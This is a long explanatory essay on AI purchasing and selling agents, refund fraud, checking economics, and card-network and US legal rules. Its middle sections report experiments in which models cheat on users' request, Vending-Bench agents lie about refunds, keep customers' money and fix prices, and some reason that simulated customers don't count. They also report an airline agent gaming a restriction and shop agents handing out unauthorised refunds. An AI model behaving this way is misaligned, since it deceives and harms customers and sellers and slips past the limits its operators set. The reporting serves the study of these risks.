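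Some people are selfish and always cheat if they can. The rest are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate in return. People can't tell which type they are dealing with. With these numbers, conditional cooperators will cooperate only if they expect at least half the people they meet to do the same, so if they make up less than half the population, everyone cheats.

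Now suppose each person can choose between a "moral AI" that can only cooperate and an unconstrained one that can do either, and both sides can see the choice. Suppose also that 40% of people are conditional cooperators. In the model, there was no cooperation before the moral AI was available. Once it is, 70% of the conditional cooperators choose it, and the others cooperate when they meet someone using it.

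Selfish people benefit the most because they keep the unconstrained AI and cheat everyone who uses the moral one. Their average payoff is 2.12, compared with about 1.31 for conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher payoff gradually becomes more common. As conditional cooperators become rarer, demand for the moral AI falls, reaching zero by the time they make up a sixth of the population.

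Ao and Wu call this logic "almost the reverse" of Hendrycks's, although the result is similar. People want the constraint at first because it works, but it then makes its users rarer. If people can recognise the other side's AI only half the time, the constraint is less useful, and demand disappears when conditional cooperators are still a third of the population. A constraint that occasionally fails is slightly more attractive than a perfect one, because its users get most of the trust and can sometimes cheat. A developer that advertised honesty but didn't check its agent's claims carefully would be offering a similar constraint.

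The outcome can change if people may refuse to deal with each other. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't, and nobody can gain by being the only one to change. Selfish people adopt the moral AI too, because otherwise nobody will trade with them. Everyone then gets a payoff of 3, so selection no longer favours selfish people over conditional cooperators. But it still does in other equilibria, so a right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome.

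The model isn't about refunds, and its main process is slow because it requires dishonest people to become more common. Its point about visible constraints applies to shops much sooner. In the refund example, an agent's false claims cost the shop $4 per purchase and bring the user $3.95 after filing costs. If a shop could recognise an agent that can't make false claims, it could charge that agent's users $4 less and be no worse off. Those users would be five cents per purchase better off than users of the dishonest agent, as long as the dishonest agent couldn't get the discount by passing as honest.

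At present, selection probably could favour agents that claim refunds. Ao and Wu describe rules published by OpenAI and Anthropic that users of their models can't override, but a published rule doesn't prove how a particular agent will behave. Under the Agent2Agent Protocol standard, agents present a card with details such as their provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify what an agent is unable to do. Refusing to deal with an agent also protects a shop only before the sale. Once the shop has accepted a card payment, the buyer can dispute the charge through the bank, whichever agent placed the order.

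## What AI systems and their users have done so far

Selection can favour careless or dishonest purchasing agents only if AI systems will behave that way when doing so is profitable. To test this directly, experimenters could give an agent a budget, a mix of reliable and unreliable sellers, and a way of checking the sellers that takes time or money. After each delivery, the agent could accept the goods, make a true claim or make a false one, and only the experimenters would know which claims were true. They could then make refunds easier to get and see whether the agent checked fewer sellers or made more false claims.

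Nobody appears to have published such a test. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) provides one necessary component, a simulated shop with AI buyers and a customer-service agent that can approve or refuse refunds under a written policy. Most of the other evidence is about people who ask machines to cheat, or about AI systems that work for the seller.

### A market without refunds

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 AI agents bought and sold goods for imaginary users over 30 days. Items and prices came from a sample of eBay listings. Agents could choose from 31 actions, such as haggling, asking for a photo, inspecting an item at a meeting and reporting another trader. None was a refund claim or a payment dispute, so a careless buyer had no way to recover a loss.

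Some agents carelessly confirmed deals without the required evidence, for instance before the scheduled delivery. The prospect of a refund can't explain this, because there were no refunds. The models may just be bad at keeping track of deliveries. If so, a guarantee would hide a weakness that developers would otherwise have a reason to fix.

Wang and colleagues then had five models take turns running 20 of the 100 agents for another seven days. Even under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers, and each did so more often under deadlines. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share of their sales that went through despite a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%, and reached 55.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from selling things the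 agents didn't have. Bad ratings might have reduced this gain over a longer run.

### What people ask machines to do

Most people won't lie for a refund themselves, but they might let a machine do it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this kind of delegation. Most used a standard honesty test, in which participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning one cent for each one they reported, two cents for each two and so on. The true rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and ten reported sixes earned 60.

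In the first study, 597 Americans either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Some of those who delegated wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a two. Others chose whether the program would learn from example reports that were honest, partly inflated or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

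| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By giving a program explicit rules | About 75% |
| By choosing its training examples | About 50% |
| By setting its goal | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method the researchers offered, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

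Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability. People can turn a dial towards profit without spelling out the lie, as they would have to when writing rules. The researchers hadn't expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, so deniability may not be the whole explanation. The 15% figure depends partly on how they counted, because only the setting at the accuracy end of the dial counted as honest. Someone who stopped one notch short was classed as a partial cheat, even if they didn't think of it as lying. The main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers instead.

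The user of a purchasing agent is in much the same position as the person with the dial. The user can give the agent a goal such as "keep my costs down" without ever telling it to claim falsely that a parcel is missing.

A supplementary experiment tested more directly how users choose agents. Participants saw agents' past die-roll reports before choosing one, and they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were also more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This is closer to refund fraud than the experiment by Hamman and colleagues, whose agents were stingy but didn't lie. But the money came from a research budget, and participants could see each agent's past reports, whereas someone choosing a shopping app may see only how much it saved other people.

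In the later studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future than delegate it. But the task was reporting die rolls, which takes little effort, and many people would be glad to stop filling in refund forms.

### How the machines responded

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. They described about a quarter of the instructions as requests for some cheating. The study found no clear evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from people.

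The researchers gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Both nearly always obeyed when asked to report honestly. When asked to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4 almost always did, but about half of the human agents reported honestly, even though they earned money for following instructions. In a further test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%.

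Participants labelled 55 of their instructions to machines as requests for full cheating. A machine that complied with 98% of such requests would carry out 54 of them. Human agents fully complied with at most about 40%, which would be 22. A machine can therefore more than double full cheating even if users don't request it more often.

The fourth study used tax reporting instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85%. The four models obeyed about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a familiar rule like paying tax makes models more cautious.

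The researchers also tried to stop the cheating by adding one of three messages. The first was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, the second called false die-roll reports dishonest, and the third forbade them outright. They put each message either in the operator's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. In the dice task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of the messages. The other three models mostly kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's request. A company running a purchasing agent would find it hard to use such bans, because it would have to foresee every kind of lie and add a ban on it to each request.

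All four models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. But in the experiment, the three newer models were all harder to restrain than GPT-4.

### Vending machines that kept the money

In the Köbis experiments, machines received explicit requests to cheat. In Vending-Bench, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and decides for itself how to treat customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI benchmarks, says the second version added hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agent starts with $500 and its score is its final bank balance. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines in the same place and can email and pay each other.

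Andon Labs, the San Francisco start-up that created Vending-Bench, a test in which AI models run a vending machine business, found that several Anthropic models cheated customers and suppliers. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists lying about refunds among the practices of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as a group. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a customer who bought an expired Snickers bar from Opus 4.6. The agent agreed to a refund and then kept the money because "every dollar matters". It finished the year with $8,017. The unofficial site Claude World quotes the agent's end-of-year notes, which credit "Refund Avoidance" with saving hundreds of dollars.

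Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none of them, while GPT-5.5 paid them all. GPT-5.5 still made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena by charging lower prices, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

A later model also withheld refunds in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and won. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $7,400 for Sol. If the $655 covers all six runs, Sol paid about $109 per run and Opus 5 about $1.40. Withholding refunds therefore saved Opus 5 roughly $108 a run, or 1.5% of its balance, which mattered much less than pricing and purchasing.

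So dishonest models didn't always earn more. Of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the one that paid refunds had the higher Arena balance. But withholding refunds was still profitable in itself, because customers couldn't dispute the charge with a bank or take the agent to court. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) because there was no clear penalty.

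### What the prompt contributed

Andon Labs' instructions told the agents to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their balance. Some online commenters thought this made the results hard to interpret, because a player may reasonably bluff in a game. Others replied that an honest agent wouldn't take those words as permission to cheat customers. The prompt can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.5 had the same goal and refunded everyone. However, the prompt probably brought out a tendency that milder instructions would have left hidden.

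The agents also often identified their setting as a simulation. Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Agents might treat real customers better, but a purchasing agent that trains in simulated shops could apply the same reasoning there and carry the habit over to real ones.

All of these agents were sellers withholding refunds they owed, whereas a dishonest purchasing agent would claim refunds it wasn't owed. Withholding is easier because the agent only has to leave an email unanswered, while a false claim requires it to say something untrue to someone who may check. The Vending-Bench results are therefore more relevant to a different danger, that shops' own agents will refuse valid claims.

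### Careless and mistaken buyers

Vending-Bench agents also have to buy stock. Andon Labs found no case of Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, lying about refunds. But Opus 4.8 sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

Opus 4.8 was thus the more honest model and the more careless buyer. Its losses lowered its own score, so selection on the final balance would have favoured Opus 4.7, which was careful with suppliers and dishonest with customers. If a guarantee had repaid the money lost to fraudulent wholesalers, carelessness would have cost Opus 4.8 much less. (Andon Labs suspects that its long reasoning filled its working memory and made it forget things, since it did much better on a setting that made it reason less.)

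The first version of the test also produced something close to a mistaken refund claim. In a 2025 paper on Vending-Bench, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describe a run in which Claude 3.5 Haiku expected a delivery too early, concluded that the supplier had taken its payment and sent nothing, and emailed increasingly wild legal threats. The model was weak even by 2025 standards, and later ones track orders much better. Its false accusation was an honest mistake, but a purchasing agent that made the same mistake with access to a bank's dispute form could have started a chargeback.

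### The fraud that Fable 5 refused to commit

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) provides the closest evidence on deliberate false claims. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier, saying that a competitor had quoted a lower price. It also formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. But it wouldn't commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it.

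Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids behaviour that is easy to detect rather than behaviour that does the most harm. Bluffing about a rival's quote is hard to catch, while outright fraud is easier to recognise. If this explanation is right, it is bad for shops, because a false report of a missing parcel is also hard to catch.

Another possibility is that models have learned from human writing that insurance fraud is a crime and that bluffing is a normal part of haggling. The results of Köbis and colleagues fit this, since their models cheated less on taxes than on dice. A model would then refuse to make a false refund claim if it recognised the claim as fraud. It might refuse when a user openly asks it to lie about a $1,000 tablet, but is less likely to when the user says only that the parcel "doesn't seem to have come" and the agent has a customer-service form to fill in.

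### A guarantee that AI buyers could not abuse

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* uses a simulated marketplace, TruthMarketTwin, to show how warranties can work when someone knows the truth. GPT-4o played both the sellers and the buyers. A seller that gave a warranty put down a deposit, which went to the buyer if a challenge succeeded.

Suppose good headphones cost a seller $60 and poor ones $20, and anything described as good sells for $100. An honest seller earns $40 a pair, and one that passes off poor headphones as good earns $80. If the dishonest seller has put down a $50 deposit and loses it when the buyer challenges the sale, it earns $30, which is less than the honest seller earns.

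The AI sellers exploited the system by misrepresenting quality when ratings were the only check on them. They deceived buyers less when they could back their claims with deposits, and the market also performed better when the researchers put sellers under financial pressure. An earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers found similar effects. These findings agree with evidence from eBay that guarantees can improve sellers' behaviour.

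Buyers in this market could not profit from a false claim, because the software paid out only if the item's recorded quality differed from its description. To test refund abuse with this simulation, researchers would have to hide the recorded quality from whoever decides the claim and reward buyers for any refund they obtain, whether or not the claim is true.

### Shop agents that give too much away

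AI agents that work for merchants sometimes make the opposite mistake to the vending machines and try to give refunds that the merchant's policy forbids. In τ-bench, a test with simulated customers, a shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. One customer is scripted to demand a PayPal refund for an order paid for another way, and to threaten to complain. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the refund to PayPal, although its instructions stated the policy.

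One program compares each action with the shop's records and blocks any that break a rule. It stopped a refund that broke the rules, and it raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of following the rules from 77.4% to 100% across simulated retail and airline services. This works for checking a payment method because the shop has a record of it, but it wouldn't help with a customer who says that a working camera arrived broken.

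When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a case in which the model got around a restriction without breaking any rule. In τ²-bench, a later version of the τ-bench test, the model acted as an airline's service agent for a customer who needed to change a basic economy ticket. The airline didn't allow changes to such tickets, so the agent was supposed to refuse. Opus 4.5 noticed that the customer could upgrade to a better cabin and then change the flight, because the restriction applied only to basic economy. This solution failed the test. Anthropic called it legitimate, but acknowledged that finding a way around intended limits could count as gaming the rules in other settings.

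The manoeuvre resembles an opportunistic claim, since nobody misstated anything but the restriction no longer served its purpose. The airline was at least paid for the upgrade. A purchasing agent with the same skill could search a shop's return policy for similar workarounds, and it would be working for the customer from the start.

Some AI shop agents make concessions simply because customers ask. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The model handed out discounts and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, according to the company's account, which is quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI.

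Some chatbots promise refunds that the company never meant to give. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger in 2022 that he could claim a reduced fare after flying, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

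An agent can also encourage a refund claim without paying it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a customer who asked a shop's agent to reclassify a return of exercise bands as defective. The shop's system had twice rejected the return. The agent, GPT-5.5, admitted that it couldn't change the classification, but gave the customer a sentence to use in a request for manual review and said the refund "should" follow once someone corrected the record. The researchers classed this as deception because nothing showed that a refund would follow. That seems a little harsh, as the agent was open about what it couldn't do. The suggested sentence may be a bigger concern for shops, since a dishonest customer could use it too.

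If shop agents give way to persistent customers, persistent purchasing agents will recover more money. A person gets tired of arguing after a few messages, while software can keep going at almost no cost. Choosing purchasing agents by how much they recover in refunds would then favour those that keep asking after a refusal, even if every claim they make is true.

### Photographs of damage that never happened

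People already use AI to support false claims, mostly by faking photographs. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) collects accounts from merchants and platform workers who had seen fake images of mould on durians, cracks along the edges of shoes and snapped phone cases. Buyers used these images to get refunds without returning the goods. Some also faked supporting documents or reused material in several claims.

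Fresh food is well suited to refund fraud with AI-generated evidence because sellers don't want spoiled goods back. In a case Wired reported in 2025, a buyer told a Chinese crab seller that most of the crabs had died and sent videos as proof. The seller noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs changed between videos and that one crab had too many legs. Police detained the buyer for eight days. Few sellers examine complaints that closely, and newer software makes fewer such errors.

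The Chinese merchants said that complaints with fake pictures lowered their shops' ratings and search rankings, even when a label identified the pictures as AI-generated.

The available figures on how often refund claims include AI-generated evidence come from Ravelin, a company that sells fraud prevention. Its 2026 survey found that two-thirds of merchants had seen such evidence, according to The Paypers' report on a webinar with the company. That share doesn't show how many fakes each merchant saw or what they cost. It also misses fakes that nobody recognised and may count merchants who mistook a real photograph for a fake.

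A fraud manager at the jeweller Pandora described a customer who wants a refund on an expensive gold or diamond piece, returns the wrong item and supports the claim with an altered photograph. Pandora therefore checks the customer's order history and earlier chargebacks as well as the photograph.

In all of these accounts, a person decided to cheat and used AI as a tool. AI reduces the skill and time needed to make a convincing false claim, and it may also make lying less uncomfortable. In a second Ravelin survey, 65% of consumers agreed that AI had made refund abuse easier, and 55% said it made the behaviour feel less wrong. These are only opinions, but if respondents answered sincerely, AI may weaken the restraint that keeps most customers honest, even when they write the claim themselves.

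## How the protections would be tightened against AI claimants

A shop that receives a refund request can check it or simply pay. Let K be the cost of a check, such as staff time spent reading tracking records. A check that exposes a false claim saves the refund R, so if s is the share of claims that are false, checking pays when

sR > K, or s > K/R.

If checking a claim costs $10 (K) and a refund is $100 (R), checking saves money only when more than 10% of claims are false. A shop with five false claims in every 100 would spend $1,000 to check all 100 and save only $500, so it pays refunds without checking.

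Lenient policies survive as long as most customers' reluctance to lie keeps the share of false claims below K/R. A small number of false claims can be enough to reach that threshold. If K/R is 10% and 90 out of 1,000 buyers claim for a real problem, checking becomes worthwhile once about 1% of the other 910 buyers, or ten people, make false claims.

### The checking game

Above the threshold, neither the shop nor the claimants can settle on always doing the same thing. If the shop never checks, everyone who can gain by lying does so, and if it checks every claim, nobody lies and the checks are wasted. Their behavior is stable only when the shop gains nothing by checking more or less often and a would-be liar does equally well by claiming or staying quiet.

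The shop is indifferent when s = K/R. By the claiming condition given earlier, the claimant is indifferent when the chance of a check is

p = (R − c − m) / (R + F),

where c is the filing cost, m the discomfort of lying and F the penalty for being caught. In the earlier example, with R and F at $100 and c and m adding up to $60, p was 20%. If an agent files the claim and the user hardly thinks about it, c and m might add up to $2, and p rises to 49%.

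The table applies both figures to a shop with 900 honest claims, assuming that every potential liar has the same c and m and that there are enough of them to reach the threshold.

| | c + m = $60 | c + m = $2 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a check | 20% | 49% |
| Honest claimants checked | 180 | 441 |
| False claims caught | 20 | 49 |
| Refunds paid on false claims | $8,000 | $5,100 |
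| Cost of checks | $2,000 | $4,900 |
| Total cost to the shop | $10,000 | $10,000 |

When claims become cheaper to file, the number of false claims and the shop's total cost don't change. Honest claimants lose, because the shop now checks 441 of them instead of 180. If a check costs each of them $5 in delay and annoyance, their total loss rises from $900 to $2,205.

Raising the penalty F to $300 lowers the chance of a check from 49% to about 25%, but false claims remain at 10%. Honest claimants benefit from the less frequent checks, provided the shop never punishes one by mistake.

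If a shop could commit to checking slightly more than 49% of claims, whatever the checks found, it would deter all the liars and spend about $4,400 checking the 900 honest claims, less than half of the $10,000. But the checks would then find no false claims, and a manager looking for savings would be tempted to cut them. A large marketplace with a published audit rate might resist that temptation better than a small shop.

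### Where the model is too simple

Real shops check the claims that look suspicious rather than a random sample, which spares most honest customers if the targeting is good. In Happy Returns' test, described earlier, staff confirmed fraud in 10% of flagged parcels, and each fraudulent parcel was worth about $261. Opening a flagged parcel was therefore worthwhile on average if it cost less than $26, even though opening every parcel might not have been.

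Agents may make targeting harder at first. Greenwood, an analyst at Juniper Research, points out that a shop loses data on keystrokes, device identity and location when an agent places the order, and that fraud tools can't yet use the data agents produce. The Paypers reports that Chargebacks911 expects systems tuned to human behaviour to flag more and more legitimate agent orders. The company sells dispute management, but its prediction is reasonable because an agent's steady, methodical browsing looks much like that of the bots these systems are meant to stop.

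AI also lowers K. Visa is testing a service that uses generative AI to write merchants' replies to chargebacks and predicts which chargebacks they can win. In the United States, Visa has since October 2025 automatically identified some purchases that meet its Compelling Evidence rule, and it planned to charge a fee for each success from April 2026. If K fell from $10 to $2, the share of false claims in the model would settle at 2%, or about 18 false claims alongside 900 honest ones. The chance of a check would still be 49%, because it depends on what claimants stand to gain. But honest customers might mind the checks less if software compared two records without asking them for anything.

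Letting shops contest disputes cheaply can also hurt honest buyers. Suppose a shop can contest a $100 dispute for 50 cents, and 5% of buyers with valid claims then give up or lose. Contesting a valid claim saves the shop $5 on average, before the 50-cent expense. Shops that once paid because arguing was too much trouble would have a reason to contest every dispute.

A check must also be accurate, which is harder when software can fake a photograph. If checks expose only half of false claims, they save an average of $50 per false claim checked. A $10 check then pays for itself only if at least 20% of claims are false, and the shop has to check 98% of claims to deter someone whose c and m total $2. If checks expose fewer than 49% of false claims, even checking every claim won't deter that person.

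Careless AI agents can make the problem worse even when nobody lies. If their poor choices double the number of true claims from 900 to 1,800, the shop can receive 200 false ones, rather than 100, before the false share exceeds 10%. Refunds for bad purchases therefore make it harder to notice refunds for parcels that were falsely reported missing.

The shop can also stop offering refunds it doesn't owe, as card issuers did with price protection. Judging by the model, false claims alone won't necessarily make it do so. If the 900 honest claims come from 10,000 orders, false claims and checks cost $1 per order, or $2.25 if the checks work only half the time. A shop will keep a generous policy if it earns more than this per order from the policy after paying the honest refunds.

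Merchants that accept cards can't withdraw from chargebacks so easily, but they can ask agents to pay another way. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, describes Coinbase's x402 protocol, which lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, digital tokens usually tied to the value of a currency. The payment settles instantly, and nobody has a right to reverse it. A shop could offer a small discount for paying this way, and an agent that compares only prices would accept it, giving up its user's chargeback rights without asking the user.

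### What US law makes of an agent's mistake

Suppose a buyer gives an agent a debit card number and asks for a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at double the price. The law firm FBT Gibbons uses this example to show a gap in Regulation E, the US rule on debit card errors. The payment probably counts as authorised because the buyer gave the agent access to the account, even though the buyer didn't want that filter. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the customer remains responsible until they tell the bank they have withdrawn the agent's authority.

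The Regulation Z test for credit cards is whether the person who made the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks such authority arguably extends to an agent that exceeds its instructions. Even then, the buyer can dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, usually at the merchant's expense.

This gives buyers an incentive to lie. By law, a buyer who truthfully says "my agent bought the wrong thing" can claim little from the bank. Saying that the filter wasn't as described, or never came, gives the buyer a much better chance. Goodwin warns merchants to expect buyers to disguise regret as one of these complaints. Even someone who wouldn't normally lie about a purchase may be tempted when left with a useless filter.

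The user could instead blame the company that provides the agent. Goodwin regards this as the unsettled part of the law, which courts would decide case by case. It gives the example of an agent that books a flight within every limit the traveller set, but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller never said that the connection had to be possible, because a human assistant would have known. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, also describes the division of losses among merchant, issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved outside straightforward fraud.

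### What Visa and Mastercard require

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin, the framework mainly requires a company that lets users order through an agent to register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records of each transaction. FBT Gibbons adds that the agent must pay with a token, which Visa's system issues for this purpose in place of the card number.

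*When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a TinyFish company blog post, quotes a clause that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The rules also require order confirmations to be available for 120 days, a common time limit for disputes, but the record of a holiday booked six months ahead could disappear before the trip.

An order confirmation shows what the agent bought, but not why it chose that item. When TinyFish published its post, Visa's and Mastercard's public dispute guides had no separate code for agent purchases and no standard place for the user's instruction. The cardholder's complaint therefore still determines which evidence counts. *User Consent in Agentic Payments*, by Chargeflow, a company that fights chargebacks for merchants, reports that Visa's Compelling Evidence rule accepts earlier purchases at more than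 one merchant from 24 October 2026. This helps when an agent orders from a shop its user has never visited.

Mastercard has acted mostly through its products. In April 2026, FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules. But Mastercard's Agent Pay programme registers and verifies each agent before it can use the network, according to Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce*. Mastercard says a version for businesses uses software to enforce the spending limits an organisation sets.

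Like the Compelling Evidence rule, these requirements mostly help against buyers who falsely deny a purchase. Greenwood notes that nobody has settled whether a merchant facing a dispute over an agent's order must prove that it fulfilled the order as advertised or that the customer had agreed to let the agent buy. A merchant could be able to prove one but not the other.

### A signed copy of the instruction

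Mastercard and Google have designed Verifiable Intent, a standard for a shared record of what the user agreed to. Fourez announced it on 5 March in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026). Mastercard's draft, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), uses digital signatures, which let others confirm who approved a record and whether anyone has changed it. A purchase without the user present takes three steps.

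1. The card issuer or another provider gives the user a signed credential tied to their device. It lasts about a year.

2. The user signs an instruction, such as to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from one named shop. The instruction identifies the agent and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.

3. The agent chooses the goods and signs two linked records, each valid for about five minutes. The card network receives the payment details, and the merchant receives the contents of the basket.

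If the user is present, they approve the final basket themselves and the third step isn't necessary.

Software can enforce the price limit and the choice of shop, but descriptions such as brand, colour and size are recorded only for information. If a user asks for black headphones and the agent buys white ones, the payment can still go through, but the record may later help the user show what went wrong.

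The record is good evidence against someone who falsely denies having given the instruction. It doesn't help disprove a false report of a missing parcel, because the agent signs its records before the seller ships anything. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, promises an audit trail that will resolve disputes quickly and fairly, but the draft leaves dispute resolution out of its scope.

The standard is also unfinished. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops standards for passwordless login, announced in April that it would build on Verifiable Intent and a related Google protocol. The latest version of that protocol lets agents pay based on earlier instructions when the user is absent, which Google calls "Human Not Present". Greenwood worries about adoption, because a merchant won't have the record if the companies involved in a sale don't use the standard.

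Merchants may get some of this evidence from the company that runs their online shop. On 25 November 2026, Shopify announced that it was giving merchants more evidence for chargebacks on orders placed through agents, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Shopify already collected and submitted dispute evidence automatically, so a small shop that would never have examined an agent's records may now be able to use them at almost no cost, which could also lower K.

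### American Express's promise

US law deals badly with truthful complaints that an AI agent made a mistaken purchase. On 14 April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect cardholders against such mistakes by registered agents. Fortune (2026) reported the announcement and noted that few people were yet using agents to shop. An executive told This Week in Fintech that the company had "launched" the protection, but American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes it as something for "the future" and the agent registration system as still under development.

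Under the published terms, which apply to US credit cards, the agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the instruction that the cardholder approved. If the purchase deviates from that instruction, the cardholder must start a return with the merchant where possible, and can then claim the full price and other reasonable costs. Purchases may not be covered if nobody can verify the instruction, such as a request for the "best" headphones.

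These conditions make false claims unusually difficult. American Express can compare the instruction with the purchase, so it doesn't have to guess what happened to a delivery. A cardholder who set an $80 limit and received $100 headphones has a clear case, while one who simply regrets buying them has none.

The guarantee does less to address carelessness by the agent. If the agent follows an instruction to buy black headphones for under $100 but buys them from an obviously fraudulent seller, the user must rely on an ordinary dispute. When the agent makes an error that the guarantee does cover, the published terms don't require the developer to repay American Express. Users who get their money back will be slower to abandon an agent that misreads their instructions, so the developer has less reason to fix it. Because the cardholder must first try to return the item, part of the cost also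 falls on the merchant, which did nothing wrong.

### Other ways to limit claims

Merchants and networks could go further. The table compares options by which behaviour they would discourage.

| Option | Lax care | Opportunistic claims | False claims | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim records for each agent | Yes | Partly | Yes, with sample checks | Honest users of a distrusted agent |
| Fee for every claim | If it is large | Small ones | Somewhat | Everyone with a valid claim |
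| Deposit, forfeited for a false claim | No | No | Yes | People short of cash or wrongly refused |
| Cap on the number of claims | For frequent shoppers | Yes | Partly | Frequent and unlucky shoppers |
| Human confirmation of each claim | No | Hardly | Yes | People who need help to claim |
| Developer liability | Yes | No | If it covers claims | Small developers, and users through prices |

An agent with many users files enough claims for a shop to judge its record quickly. A shop could check a random sample of 100 claims for $1,000. If the agent files 10,000 claims a year, that works out to ten cents per claim. The shop would expect to find two false claims in the sample if 2% of the agent's claims are false, and about 20 if 20% are. Counting claims without checking them would make the careless but honest agent in the earlier example look worse than the careful liar.

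Visa describes payment tokens tied to a particular agent and separate identifiers for purchases by agents, which could supply part of such a record. But these tokens and identifiers show which agent bought the item, and the user may file the claim by hand or through other software. An honest user may also be penalized for what strangers did with the same agent. New agents would have no record, and shops might treat them with suspicion.

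A $20 claim fee raises the cost of claiming from $2 to $22, so the shop needs to check 39% of claims instead of 49%. A $50 deposit that the claimant forfeits if a check shows the claim is false allows the same reduction in checks, because it raises a caught claimant's total loss from $200 to $250. Honest claimants always pay the fee, but they lose the deposit only if the shop wrongly judges their claim false. The deposit would still exclude anyone who can't spare $50 while waiting for a $100 refund.

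Neither the deposit nor the fee would do much about carelessness at these levels. In the earlier example, care was worthwhile only if each mistake cost the user more than $37.50. The deposit is returned after a true claim. With a filing cost of $1, the fee would have to exceed $36.50, which is a lot to charge someone whose headphones arrived broken. In the United States, an issuer also can't charge a cardholder for resolving a billing error that really occurred.

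A cap of four refunds a year can make a careful agent the better choice for someone who shops a lot. In 100 purchases of $100 each, the careless agent makes ten mistakes on average. Its user gets refunds for four and bears the loss on the other six, for a total cost of $604, compared with $302 for the careful agent. Someone who makes only 20 purchases would rarely reach the cap, so the careless agent would remain cheaper. Caps are hardest on people who buy nearly everything online because they are housebound or live far from shops. A cap also encourages dishonest users to save their four claims for expensive items.

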